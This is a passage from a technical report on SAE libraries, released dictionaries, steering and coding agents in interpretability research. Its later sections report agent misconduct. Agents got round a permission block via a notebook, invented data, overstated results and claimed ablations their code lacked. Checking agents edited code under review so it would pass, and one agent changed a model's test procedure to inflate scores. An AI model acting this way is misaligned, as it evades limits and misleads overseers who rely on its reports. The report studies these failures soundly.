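| SAELens | L1, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, matching pursuit | Optional | Not covered in the training guide | Version 6, with a tutorial for the 2026 benchmark SynthSAEBench |
| dictionary_learning | Eight, including BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | – | No | – |
| Sparsify | TopK and GroupMax, for SAEs and transcoders | No, but planned | Copies each SAE on every GPU, or puts different layers on different GPUs | Version 1.3.0 |
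| OpenSAE | – | – | Yes | In use in 2026 |
| CLT-Forge | JumpReLU cross-layer transcoders | Yes, compressed | Data parallelism, FSDP or feature sharding | Released in 2026 |

dictionary_learning suits people who want to invent new kinds of SAE. Marks, Karvonen and Mueller developed it on top of nnsight, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Karvonen, in *Adam Karvonen's Shortform*, says that adding a design takes a single file of about 350 lines. The library also works with SAEBench and comes with baseline SAEs for comparison, but it lacks the fast GPU kernels that large models need.

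Sparsify suits people who want standard SAEs for many layers of a model. EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* describes it as a lean library with few options. Sparsify computes activations as training needs them and scales the learning rate with the inverse square root of the number of latents, a rule that Gao and colleagues found.

One of its example commands trains an SAE on every second layer of Llama 3 8B, using eight GPUs and at most 48 GB of memory on each. Each GPU trains the SAEs for different layers, so this doesn't help when a dictionary is too wide for one GPU. CLT-Forge can split a dictionary's latents across GPUs, but it is built for cross-layer transcoders.

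EleutherAI and Decode Research also disagree about which designs are out of date. EleutherAI doesn't plan to support the L1 penalty because it considers TopK better in every respect, while Decode Research now advises against plain TopK for most purposes. SAELens is probably the best library for a beginner with one GPU because it has the widest choice of designs and the fullest documentation. Nous Research's *Saelens* is an instruction file that explains to coding agents how to use the library.

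### What a library user still pays

Libraries save programming time but not much computation. Decode Research says a decent SAE for a real language model usually takes hours to train on a single A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. Wider dictionaries and longer training require much more computation.

*Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used OpenSAE to train two dictionaries, each 64 times as wide as the activations. The first, for layer 27 of Qwen3-1.7B, took 29 hours on four A100s (116 GPU-hours). The second, for layer 27 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, took 44 hours on eight A100s (352 GPU-hours). At $2 per GPU-hour, they would cost about $230 and $700.

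A better library probably couldn't have cut the first run's GPU-hours by much. The training text came to 80 GB, or roughly 20 billion tokens. Running a model with 1.7 billion parameters over that many tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 120 hours on one A100 at half its top speed. The second run used the same text and a slightly smaller model but took three times as many GPU-hours, and Jing and colleagues don't explain why. Using a library doesn't guarantee that a run will be efficient, so it helps to compare the speed of a short trial with an estimate like this one.

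Jing and colleagues used SAEs to choose and order mathematics problems for training a language model. Training the two SAEs took 468 GPU-hours, more than any other part of preparing the data. Selecting the problems took 32.6 GPU-hours, and encoding the full set with an SAE took about one. They had to train their own SAEs because nobody had released any for Qwen models when they began.

### Released dictionaries

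Four large suites now cover open models from three families. Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* for Gemma 3, and Llama Scope covers one of Meta's Llama models. The other two come from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Its Qwen Team produced *Qwen-Scope* (2026), and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen3-Instruct SAE.

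| Suite | Models | Sites | Layers | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 with 270 million, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, base and chat versions | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, transcoders | All, with more choice at four layers | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, transcoders | All 32 | 32,000 and 128,000 |
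| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, all base except one | Residual stream | All | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 chat models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs (8B: residual stream only) | All (8B: layers 0 to 8) | 16,000 and 65,000 |

These suites contain far more dictionaries than most research groups could train. Llama Scope has 256. Qwen-Scope has 544, counting two for every layer of each model. In Gemma Scope 2, the basic set for the largest base model alone covers 62 layers, three sites, two widths and two sparsity levels, for a total of 744 SAEs if it includes every combination of width and sparsity.

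Released dictionaries also address many of the training problems covered earlier. *Qwen-Scope* reports that almost all its SAEs have a negligible number of dead latents, thanks to the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues. Its developers also excluded extremely large activations, which were most common at the first token of a text and would have destabilised training.

Loading a released dictionary takes a few lines:

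```python
import sae_lens

suite = "gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post"
choice = "layer_17_width_64k_l0_medium"
dictionary = sae_lens.SAE.from_pretrained(release=suite, sae_id=choice)
```

The example on Google DeepMind's download page uses layer 12, but according to the technical paper, the widest choice of SAEs for this model is at layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. The code above therefore uses layer 17. On the same download page, Google DeepMind recommends dictionaries with 64,000 or 256,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes.

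Users also share smaller sets of SAEs. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, by dams2005, provides SAEs for an open reasoning model, packaged for SAELens. Such sets can fill gaps, but anyone using them should check their quality first, for example with SAEBench's core test.

### What the suites leave out

The largest model in any of the four suites has 35 billion parameters. Kimi K2 Thinking is far larger, and Goodfire had to train its own SAE for it. Released dictionaries therefore save the most work on models that already take fairly little compute to study.

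Outside researchers can't apply dictionaries to closed models because they can't read the activations a dictionary needs as input. Anthropic and OpenAI can train dictionaries on their own models, but publishing one would be of little use to outsiders.

A new model also has no suite until someone trains one, and the suite may not include the version a researcher wants. Jing and colleagues suggest that later projects can use *Qwen-Scope* instead of training SAEs. It could probably replace their dictionary for Qwen3-1.7B, although it covers the base version and its dictionaries for that model are only a quarter as wide. It has no dictionary for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which accounted for three quarters of their training cost.

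A released suite may lack the dictionaries that some analyses need. *Qwen-Scope* has only residual-stream SAEs, so its users can't trace circuits through the MLP blocks with transcoders. *Gemma Scope 2* has transcoders for every layer, but it has cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

Qwen3-Instruct SAE would add dictionaries for the attention and MLP outputs of some Qwen chat models. The team trained it on 14 GPUs and promised to release the code and weights within months of the paper, but other teams can't use it until then. Its training data set, FineWeb-Edu, is public, whereas Google DeepMind and the Qwen Team used private data, which makes their dictionaries harder to reproduce.

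A dictionary for one model can sometimes help with another. Jing and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B over their mathematics problems and used latents from an SAE for that model to order the problems for training a Qwen model. The Qwen model then averaged 50.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 49.5% for ordinary training and 52.5% when they used an SAE for Qwen3-1.7B, so the Llama SAE gave only about a third of the gain. This approach works only for sorting texts, because Llama's latents reveal nothing about how the Qwen model computes its answers.

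### From a base model to its chat version

Companies usually make a chat model by training a base model further on conversations and instructions. The two models have the same layers and activation width, so a dictionary for the base model can run unchanged on the chat model. It works well if the extra training left most feature directions in place.

Google DeepMind's earlier experiments indicated that moving an SAE from a base model to a chat model typically preserves its reconstruction quality and interpretability, and doesn't require replacing a large fraction of its latents.

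A base model's SAE is most likely to fail on a chat model where the chat model does something the base model rarely does. The SAE's training data may have contained few refusals or few of the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, so the SAE may have no latents for them. Long reinforcement learning could also move the feature directions further than ordinary chat training does. A team can check how well an SAE transfers between a particular pair of models in an afternoon.

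1. Collect activations from the chat model on a sample of conversations.
2. Run the base model's SAE on them and measure the unexplained variance, along with the increase in the chat model's prediction loss when the reconstructions replace its activations.
3. Compare both numbers with those for the base model on ordinary text.
4. Read some of the conversations that activate the latents of interest and check that the labels still fit.

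The last step matters because reconstruction can stay good while individual latents change, as Yeung's compression tests showed.

If the results are poor, fine-tuning the dictionary takes much less compute than starting again. Google DeepMind made all its SAEs for Gemma 3 chat models this way. It took user prompts from two public conversation datasets, had each chat model write its own responses, and continued training the base model's SAEs on the resulting activations. This converged faster than training from scratch and made sparsity easier to control. Researchers can also compare each new dictionary directly with the old one to study what chat training changed. Sparsify has an option for fine-tuning an existing SAE.

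Fine-tuning can also give a dictionary a different goal. An SAE normally learns to reconstruct activations, including parts that hardly affect the model's output. For a few of its dictionaries, Google DeepMind added a short final stage with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}.$$

MSE is the reconstruction error. KL measures how much the model's predictions change when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. Training treats $\alpha$ as a constant that brings the two terms to the same size, so $\beta$ sets their relative weight. With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary SAE training, and with $\beta = 1$ the two terms count equally. The stage is short because the dictionary already reconstructs well, but each step runs the rest of the language model forwards and backwards.

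He et al. instead trained their SAEs for Qwen3 chat models from scratch on web text. Training from scratch takes more computation, and web text contains few conversations. They still found a latent connected with refusals in each of the two models they tested.

### Probes and steering vectors

Many teams may not need an SAE. Two simpler methods also work with directions in the activations, and both can require far fewer resources when a team already knows which concept it wants to study.

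A probe is a small classifier that uses an activation to predict whether a concept is present, such as whether a statement is a lie. A linear probe at the Gemma 2 9B site used earlier has 3,585 parameters, compared with about 117 million in the dictionary of 16,384 latents. The probe can train on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples instead of billions of tokens.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The simplest version subtracts the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another:

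$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Adding the direction $r$ during a conversation can make a chat model refuse harmless requests, and removing it can make the model comply with harmful ones. Researchers can steer a model with an SAE in the same way, by adding the decoder direction of a single latent.

Google DeepMind, which has released more of these dictionaries than anyone else, acknowledges that a full suite takes a lot of resources compared with either method. In 2025 it wrote that it had become less excited about basic research into new SAE designs and more interested in tracing large circuits and in real tasks such as debugging strange behaviour. Its list of open problems includes how well SAEs perform against simple baselines, including steering vectors.

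The evidence on steering is mixed. He et al. cite two papers from 2025. The title of the AxBench benchmark paper says that even simple baselines outperform SAEs, while the title of a paper by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov says that SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features. These claims are compatible, since a dictionary could contain a good direction that is hard to find among thousands of others.

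When He and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B with their refusal latent, its refusal rate on the unsafe prompts in one test set rose from 68.5% to 95%, but the rate on safe prompts also rose, from 3.2% to 51.6%. Steering with a random latent almost eliminated refusals on unsafe prompts, so the choice of latent clearly matters. However, the team didn't report how well steering would have worked with the refusal vectors it had already computed to choose a layer. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show that the SAE was worth training.

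### Why some teams still use SAEs

The best argument for SAEs is that they can help when nobody knows in advance what to look for. An SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without the labelled examples that a probe needs.

*Qwen-Scope* describes a Qwen3 model that answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by their activity on that response and found a strongly active one for Chinese text. Suppressing it removed the Chinese from the answer. This required one bad response and an existing dictionary, although it is a single case and the cause was easy to guess.

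The argument is weaker for another method in the same paper, which finds latents by comparing their average activity on texts with and without a concept. Anyone who has those two sets of texts can get a steering vector without an SAE by subtracting one set's average activations from the other's. The dictionary then helps only if a single latent gives a more precise direction than the subtraction, or if a readable label is valuable in itself.

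Jing and colleagues make one of the more direct comparisons of methods with and without an SAE. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using information from inside a model to either select or order the problems. They ran each method once with raw activations or gradients and once with the SAE's version of them.

| Method | Average score, raw | Average score, SAE |
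|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49.5% | – |
| Selecting problems | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| Ordering and grouping problems | 50.3% | 52.5% |

The SAE did better by about two percentage points in both cases. The same selection and order also raised the average score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 60.0% to 61.9%, so the compute spent on the SAEs can be spread over several training runs. But an SAE doesn't guarantee such a gain, since another published method that selects problems with SAE features scored 50.1% in the same tests, about the same as two methods that don't use SAEs. The comparison between raw and SAE features also covers only mathematics and one small model. The SAE for Llama did no better than raw activations from a Qwen model, so much of the benefit seems to depend on having a dictionary for a suitable model.

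Circuit tracing is another reason to keep using dictionaries, because a probe for one concept can't show how thousands of features combine to produce an answer. Google DeepMind compared attribution graphs for a prompt on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model. Graphs built with cross-layer transcoders accounted for the same share of the influence on the model's answer with fewer latents than graphs built with single-layer transcoders.

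It therefore makes sense for most teams to start with a probe or steering vector if they can collect examples of the concept, and with a released dictionary if they can't. Training a new SAE is easier to justify for a model that no suite covers, for behaviour too rare to appear in the existing training data, or for research on SAEs themselves.

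## What coding agents have done in sparse autoencoder research

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and debugs code over many steps with little supervision. Researchers have used coding agents to design SAEs, search trained ones for useful latents and check other people's interpretability results. The agents have done best on tasks that can be scored quickly and automatically. They often misinterpret their own experiments, so people still have to check what they report.

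### Chanin's overnight experiment

In the March 2026 post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin describes having Claude Opus 4.6 improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench, which uses artificial activations with about 16,000 known features. The features overlap, tend to appear together and form hierarchies, which makes them hard for an SAE to separate. Each SAE takes about 20 minutes, so one GPU can run about 36 experiments in 12 hours.

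The benchmark has two main scores. The first, F1, treats each latent as a detector for its matching feature. If $P$ is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is really present, and $R$ is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The second score, MCC, is the average cosine similarity between the latents' directions and the true feature directions.

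Chanin wrote a task file and ran the same short prompt in a loop. In each round, Claude picked an idea, wrote the code, trained the SAE and wrote a report. Chanin sometimes added or removed ideas in the file. The best SAE from earlier work had an F1 of 0.88. Claude raised this to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day. A logistic regression probe, which is trained on the right answers, also scores 0.97, and Chanin had not thought an SAE could match it.

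MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. It could not go much higher, because the SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,000 features. When Chanin trained a decoder of that width on the true feature values, its MCC was about 0.87.

Five changes produced these gains.

| Change | What it does | Whose idea |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering $k$ during training | Starts with more active latents than the target | An option in Chanin's code that Claude tried unprompted |
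| Blocking some gradients in a Matryoshka SAE | Trains each inner dictionary only on its own reconstruction and the full one | An option in Chanin's code, which he also hinted at |
| LISTA encoder | Corrects the encoder's first estimate | Claude's |
| TERM loss | Gives more weight to badly reconstructed activations | Claude's |
| Sorting latents by frequency | Keeps the most frequent latents in the innermost dictionary | Chanin's, with Claude writing the code |

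Claude found LISTA and TERM in papers online and adapted them to this task, although Chanin had told it to look at related fields. LISTA added a few percentage points, while TERM made very little difference. TERM replaces the average loss with

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{t\ell_j}\right),$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on activation $j$. Claude used a $t$ of about 0.002, so an activation whose loss is 100 higher than another's counts about 1.2 times as much.

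Claude also made a serious mistake in one round, when it confidently reported that the new idea didn't work even though a bug had kept the experiment from testing it. It found the bug and repeated the experiment only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. This kind of error is easy to miss, because people are less likely to recheck a failure than a surprising success. Claude also tended to keep building on the first changes that worked, and Chanin had to push it to try very different ideas.

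### How the LISTA encoder works

An ordinary SAE encoder estimates every latent in a single step, so interference between overlapping directions can make it select the wrong latent.

Older methods for finding sparse combinations avoid this by refining the estimate repeatedly. At each step, one such method, the iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm (ISTA), rebuilds the input from its current estimate, measures the error, adjusts the estimate and sets small values to zero. LISTA, from a 2010 paper, is a neural network trained to approximate ISTA's answer in fewer steps.

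Claude's version adds one correction to a BatchTopK encoder. The encoder first makes its usual estimate:

$$h = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \text{TopK}(h).$$

It then calculates the reconstruction error $r$, runs that through the same encoder matrix and adds a fraction $\eta$ of the result to the first estimate:

$$r = x - b_{\text{dec}} - W_{\text{dec}}\,z, \qquad h' = h + \eta\,W_{\text{enc}}\,r, \qquad z' = \text{TopK}(h').$$

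Claude got the best results with $\eta = 0.3$.

For example, suppose an SAE has three latents and keeps two. All directions have length one, and each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. Directions 1 and 2 have a dot product of 0.6, and direction 3 is perpendicular to both. The activation contains feature 1 at strength 1 and feature 3 at strength 0.5.

| Latent | True strength | First estimate | After the correction |
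|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 (kept) | 0.89 (kept) |
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 (kept) | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 (kept) |

The first estimate selects latent 2 by mistake because its direction overlaps with feature 1's. The reconstruction then contains too much of direction 2 and none of direction 3. The correction lowers latent 2 and raises latent 3, so the encoder now selects the right pair.

The correction requires a second multiplication by the full encoder matrix. With sparse kernels, the first multiplication already takes up most of the computation, so training could take nearly twice as long.

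Claude's version of LISTA reuses one encoder matrix and learns the dictionary at the same time, whereas the original learns separate matrices for each step and uses a fixed dictionary. In follow-up tests, Chanin and Claude tried using more than three corrections, learning $\eta$, and using separate encoder matrices. These SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents matched the true features less well.

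Extra corrections may also have done badly because of a bug. From the second correction on, the code in Chanin's post subtracts the new reconstruction from the previous error instead of from the original activation, so $r$ is no longer the reconstruction error. If Claude's full code does the same, a fixed version might benefit from more than one step.

### Noise, overfitting and real models

An agent that tries many ideas and keeps the one with the best score will sometimes keep one that was just lucky. If a team trains 50 equally good SAEs, the best score will on average be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. Agents can run many more experiments than people, so they have more chances to get a lucky score.

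One commenter on Chanin's post raised this objection based on experience with automated research on probes. In that project, a large early improvement came from random variation, so the researchers used separate data for their main results. The commenter also noted that the last improvement in a similar experiment by Karpathy was a change of random seed. Chanin agreed that much automated research would turn out to be noise, probably including some of his own. He thought it would still be worthwhile if 90% was noise and the rest led to real insights.

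Random variation could easily explain a gain as small as TERM's, but it is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 0.88 to 0.97. Overfitting is a greater concern for the whole rise, because Claude tuned every change on one set of artificial features. Chanin suspected that Claude had adapted too closely to them and planned to test this by building more artificial models with different properties.

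Bussmann had run a group of Claude agents on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, and they reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method. After the encoder has selected its latents, this method calculates a score for each one:

$$s_i = r \cdot d_i + z_i\,\|d_i\|^2.$$

Without latent $i$, the reconstruction error would be $r + z_i d_i$, and $s_i$ measures how much of that error lies along the latent's direction. The method removes latents with low scores, which make up about a third of those selected. In the example above, the first estimate wrongly selects latent 2, which gets a score of zero.

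This result also shows that the probe's 0.97 was not an upper limit. But Bussmann had not tested the method on a language model either.

Chanin's own tests on language models were inconclusive, though the LISTA encoder change seemed to break SAEs there. He was almost certain that sorting latents by frequency helped, but proving it would have required the kind of expensive comparison described earlier. He also doubted that Claude would have done as well if each experiment had involved training SAEs on a language model and running SAEBench.

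### Agents that train SAEs on real activations

Later in 2026, a team at the research company Sakana AI gave agents this harder task. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs research projects from the first idea to a written paper. One agent proposes a hypothesis and writes a checklist for testing it. A second agent edits the code, runs the experiment and measures the result. Several pairs work in parallel and share their conclusions.

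For the SAE task, the agents started with a TopK SAE and had to improve its reconstruction of activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B at a fixed sparsity. Each project had 20 iterations of up to one hour on two H100s, for a total of at most 40 H100-hours. The team tried 14 combinations of language model and agent software, with models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

Claude Opus 5 produced the paper that an automatic reviewer rated highest for this task. The paper's encoder selects latents in two rounds, with the second presumably covering what the first left unexplained, and then refines their values in four learned steps. On new data, its reconstruction error was 28.8% to 53.8% lower than that of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with the same sparsity, but training took about 40 times as long. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary SAEs the same amount of computation, which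 could be enough to train a much wider dictionary.

The new SAE also scored worse on a test of whether changing selected latents has the intended effect. If this was SAEBench's TPP test, the score is only weak evidence, since Chanin's audit found that test unreliable. But Chanin's experiment had already linked more elaborate encoders to better reconstruction and worse latents. Lange and colleagues don't treat the lower error as proof that the latents are easier to interpret.

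In the experiment, an agent trained working SAEs on small language models and substantially improved a chosen score. The experiment didn't establish that the agent had found a better SAE for interpretability research, which is harder to measure automatically.

### Choosing latents from a finished dictionary

Many researchers use released dictionaries and only need to find the right latent. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on this with 20 tasks. In each task, the agent had to choose the best latent for a concept, such as Portuguese text, tax filing or cats, from a *Gemma Scope* dictionary of 131,072 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

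The agents used a ready-made tool that runs the model and the SAE. An agent could send it up to 64 texts at a time and ask which latents were most active or how active particular latents were. After submitting one latent, the agent received three scores.

- Rank compares how strongly the latent is active, relative to the whole dictionary, with an expert's choice. If their average positions on relevant texts are $r_f$ and $r_{\text{exp}}$, the score is $200\,r_{\text{exp}}/(r_f + r_{\text{exp}})$, so a latent equal to the expert's gets 100.
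- Activation measures how well the latent separates texts about the concept from similar and unrelated texts. A perfect separation scores 100 and guessing scores 0.
- Steering measures how much more the concept appears in the model's answers when the latent's direction is added. The comparison is with normal answers or with a random direction, whichever shows more of the concept.

The overall score is the average of the three. The table includes the best agents on each measure and the lowest overall.

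| Agent | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's choices | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The other five agents used Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. The benchmark doesn't include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which Lange and colleagues used soon afterwards, so it probably understates what the best agents can do now. Scores rose with general ability across the models tested (rank correlation 0.80).

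The agents often designed good experiments. For example, while looking for a latent for cats, Claude Opus 5 found one with an activation of 32.9 on sentences about cats. Claude then tested it on unrelated phrases containing the letters "cat", and the activation was 44.0 on "Copycat killer" and 24.5 on "Catalytic converter". Claude correctly rejected the latent because it detected the letters, not the animal.

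The agents were less reliable at interpreting the results. In the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 wrote suitable test sentences in three languages but chose a latent that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 was looking for a latent for descriptions of patients' symptoms. The one it chose had an activation of 70.3 on a medical history with no symptoms in it, which GLM-5.2 dismissed as negligible in its report.

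The steering test was unfair to the agents, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. They couldn't try steering before submitting a latent, so they had to guess its effect from the texts that activated it. An agent with a steering tool could test a shortlist and would probably do better. Tan and colleagues also used the evaluation texts, which the agents never saw, to check most of the expert's choices.

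The rank score is also very strict, and it can be low even for a latent that would suit a researcher who wants to steer the model. GPT-5.6 Sol found a latent that separated Portuguese from the other texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's, scoring 88.8 against 85.0. But the latent's average position was 643rd out of 131,072, compared with 13th for the expert's, so its rank score was only 4. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score for the task was 64, compared with 95 for the expert.

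### Labelling latents and circuits

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) combines this kind of search with labelling, using a two-agent system called InterpAgent.

1. FeatureFinder runs groups of prompts through the model and uses statistical tests to find latents that are more active on one group than on the others. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4% of them.
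2. FeatureExplainer proposes labels for a latent. For each label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not, checks the predictions and revises the label.

One latent had an ordinary label that described it as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The agent tested the latent and found that it responded to informal French in such texts. When several different labels fit equally well, the system reports that the latent probably has more than one meaning.

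The broader comparison with ordinary labels is less convincing. The agent revised each label up to four times, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando counted how often a revised label scored highest. One did for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if five labels were equally good and their scores were independent, one of the four revised labels would score highest 80% of the time. The revised labels resemble one another, which lowers that figure, but the percentages still don't clearly show that revision helps. A better test would compare only the final label with the original, using texts not used in the revisions.

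Other agents explain circuits, the sets of model components that together produce a particular behaviour. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 84 small transformers whose circuits are known. Its agent, HyVE, receives an already located circuit and has to explain each component. It looks at the component's activity, forms a hypothesis and tests the hypothesis by changing that activity.

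The best model assigned the right type of role to 79% of components. Its code also ran more reliably than the other three models' code.

| Model | Right type of role | Code runs without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 62% |

GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but almost half its code runs failed, even though Khan and colleagues supplied helper code for reading and changing activations. The agent could correct its code and try again, so a failed run didn't always ruin the experiment. In another test, on an arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of 10 components correctly.

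### Goodfire's research agent

Goodfire has used agents throughout its interpretability work. Its *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes Scribe, an agent that runs experiments. In an early test, Goodfire gave Scribe code for loading Evo 2 (a model trained on DNA), an SAE for that model and the *E. coli* genome, and asked only for interesting latents related to known biology. Scribe found a latent that is active on genes for ribosomal RNA. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had also found this latent and included it in their paper on Evo 2.

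This shows that an agent can pick out a meaningful latent without being told what to look for. But an agent can sometimes repeat a published result from memory, so Khan and colleagues left a famous circuit out of their benchmark.

Goodfire's main practical lesson was to let agents work in a Jupyter notebook, which runs code in small pieces and keeps the results in memory. An agent can then load a large model once and run many experiments on it. If it writes ordinary scripts instead, a small mistake after the model has loaded can force it to start over. Notebooks also keep the code, figures and explanations together, so people can check the work more easily.

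Giving agents access to a notebook can create a security problem. Goodfire's agents sometimes tried to install software, hit a permission block and then installed it through the notebook. Teams need to restrict what notebook code can do as well as what the agent can run directly.

Goodfire also found that agents were too optimistic about their results, in three ways.

- They took shortcuts, such as inventing data when a bug prevented them from getting real data.
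- They presented weak results as positive, for example by calling an F1 of 0.5 a meaningful signal.
- They accepted results that were too good to be true, such as 100% accuracy caused by a bug.

A second agent can catch some of these errors by reviewing the work during or after the experiment. In one case, GPT-5 found a mistake in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. People still had to check the results, and this checking became the main limit on how many experiments were worth running.

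Goodfire reports that good documentation makes agents more effective. Instruction files can provide it. Chanin's task file set a goal and suggested ideas. The Nous Research file for SAELens should save an agent from working out the library's settings by trial and error. Goodfire also found that instruction files can't fully replace a researcher's memory of a long project, including failed ideas and informal discussions.

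### Checking agents' claims against their code

In a November 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan argued that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing them. Some agents claimed to have run ablations, which remove part of a model to see what changes, but their code contained none. Readers could not detect this from the written report alone.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested MechEvalAgent, a system that reruns the code behind interpretability research, on 30 projects. Agents had produced 20 of these, half by repeating published studies and half by investigating open questions. People had written the other ten.

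MechEvalAgent uses Claude Code and Goodfire's notebook tool to check each project in three ways.

1. It compares the report with the plan and the code to see whether the evidence supports the conclusions.
2. It runs the code, and a separate agent repeats the study without seeing the original report.
3. It tests whether the findings also hold for a new model or new data.

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one consistency check. Common causes included errors in loading models, arrays of the wrong shape and missing software. Some errors affected the conclusions. One agent wrote that its results strongly supported a circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another calculated its main measure on only the first 20 examples without saying so, and got 0.66, compared with 0.72 on the full data.

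MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on over 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts identified, plus 51 that they missed. Agreement fell to about 45% when the system did not run the code. The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, while the system usually took less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human's.

These numbers probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. Bai and colleagues ran the system three times on each project and counted a problem if any run reported it, whereas only one expert checked each project. The three experts also co-wrote the paper. Even so, many of the problems, such as missing files and code that doesn't run, are easy for anyone to confirm.

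In early tests, the checking agents sometimes edited the code they were supposed to check so that it would pass, despite instructions not to. The team responded by restricting access to the files and tracking every change.

Automatic checks also catch only the problems that someone thought to write rules for. When Lange and colleagues had agents improve the training of a mathematics model, one agent, in two of its three runs, also changed how the model took its test. It had the model answer each question several times and submit the most common answer, which raised the score without improving the training. No rule prohibited this, so the system accepted the results, and the team discovered the change only in a manual review.

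### The stages that people supplied

The agents in these projects worked mainly on the later stages of the SAE pipeline.

| Project | What the agent did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Chanin's experiment | Designed, trained and scored SAEs | Artificial activations, a starting SAE, the benchmark and some ideas |
| The Agentic Scientist | Designed and trained SAEs, analysed them and wrote a paper | The language models, a starting SAE and the evaluation |
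| SAEScientist-Bench | Chose latents | The dictionary, the concepts and a tool for measuring activity |
| InterpAgent | Found, labelled and tested latents | Finished dictionaries, TransformerLens and SAELens |
| HyVE | Explained parts of circuits | Located circuits and helper code |
| Scribe on Evo 2 | Found latents and plotted their activity | The model, the SAE, the data and code to load them |
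| MechEvalAgent | Reran and checked research | Finished projects and a checklist |

None of these tasks required capturing activations from a trillion-parameter model or splitting a very wide dictionary across hundreds of GPUs. Chanin's experiment had no language model to run. The instructions for the Sakana AI project let agents change how the code loaded activations and distributed the work, but Lange and colleagues highlight changes to the encoder, the losses and dictionary training.

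The projects therefore can't show whether agents could do the heavier engineering. There are some signs that they can help, such as the hooks agents added to vLLM-Lens and Larson's plan to have Claude draft TransformerLens adapters. Companies may also use agents for such work without reporting it. Goodfire wrote in 2025 that all its researchers and engineers used AI tools every day, but didn't say which parts of its infrastructure those tools wrote.

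Engineering may suit agents better than research because the results are easier to check. A new hook should return the same activations as a slower, trusted one, and a sparse kernel should give the same output as dense multiplication, apart from rounding. An agent can test both automatically and measure the speed, but no single score shows whether an SAE has learned the right features.

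## Work that still needs specialist engineers

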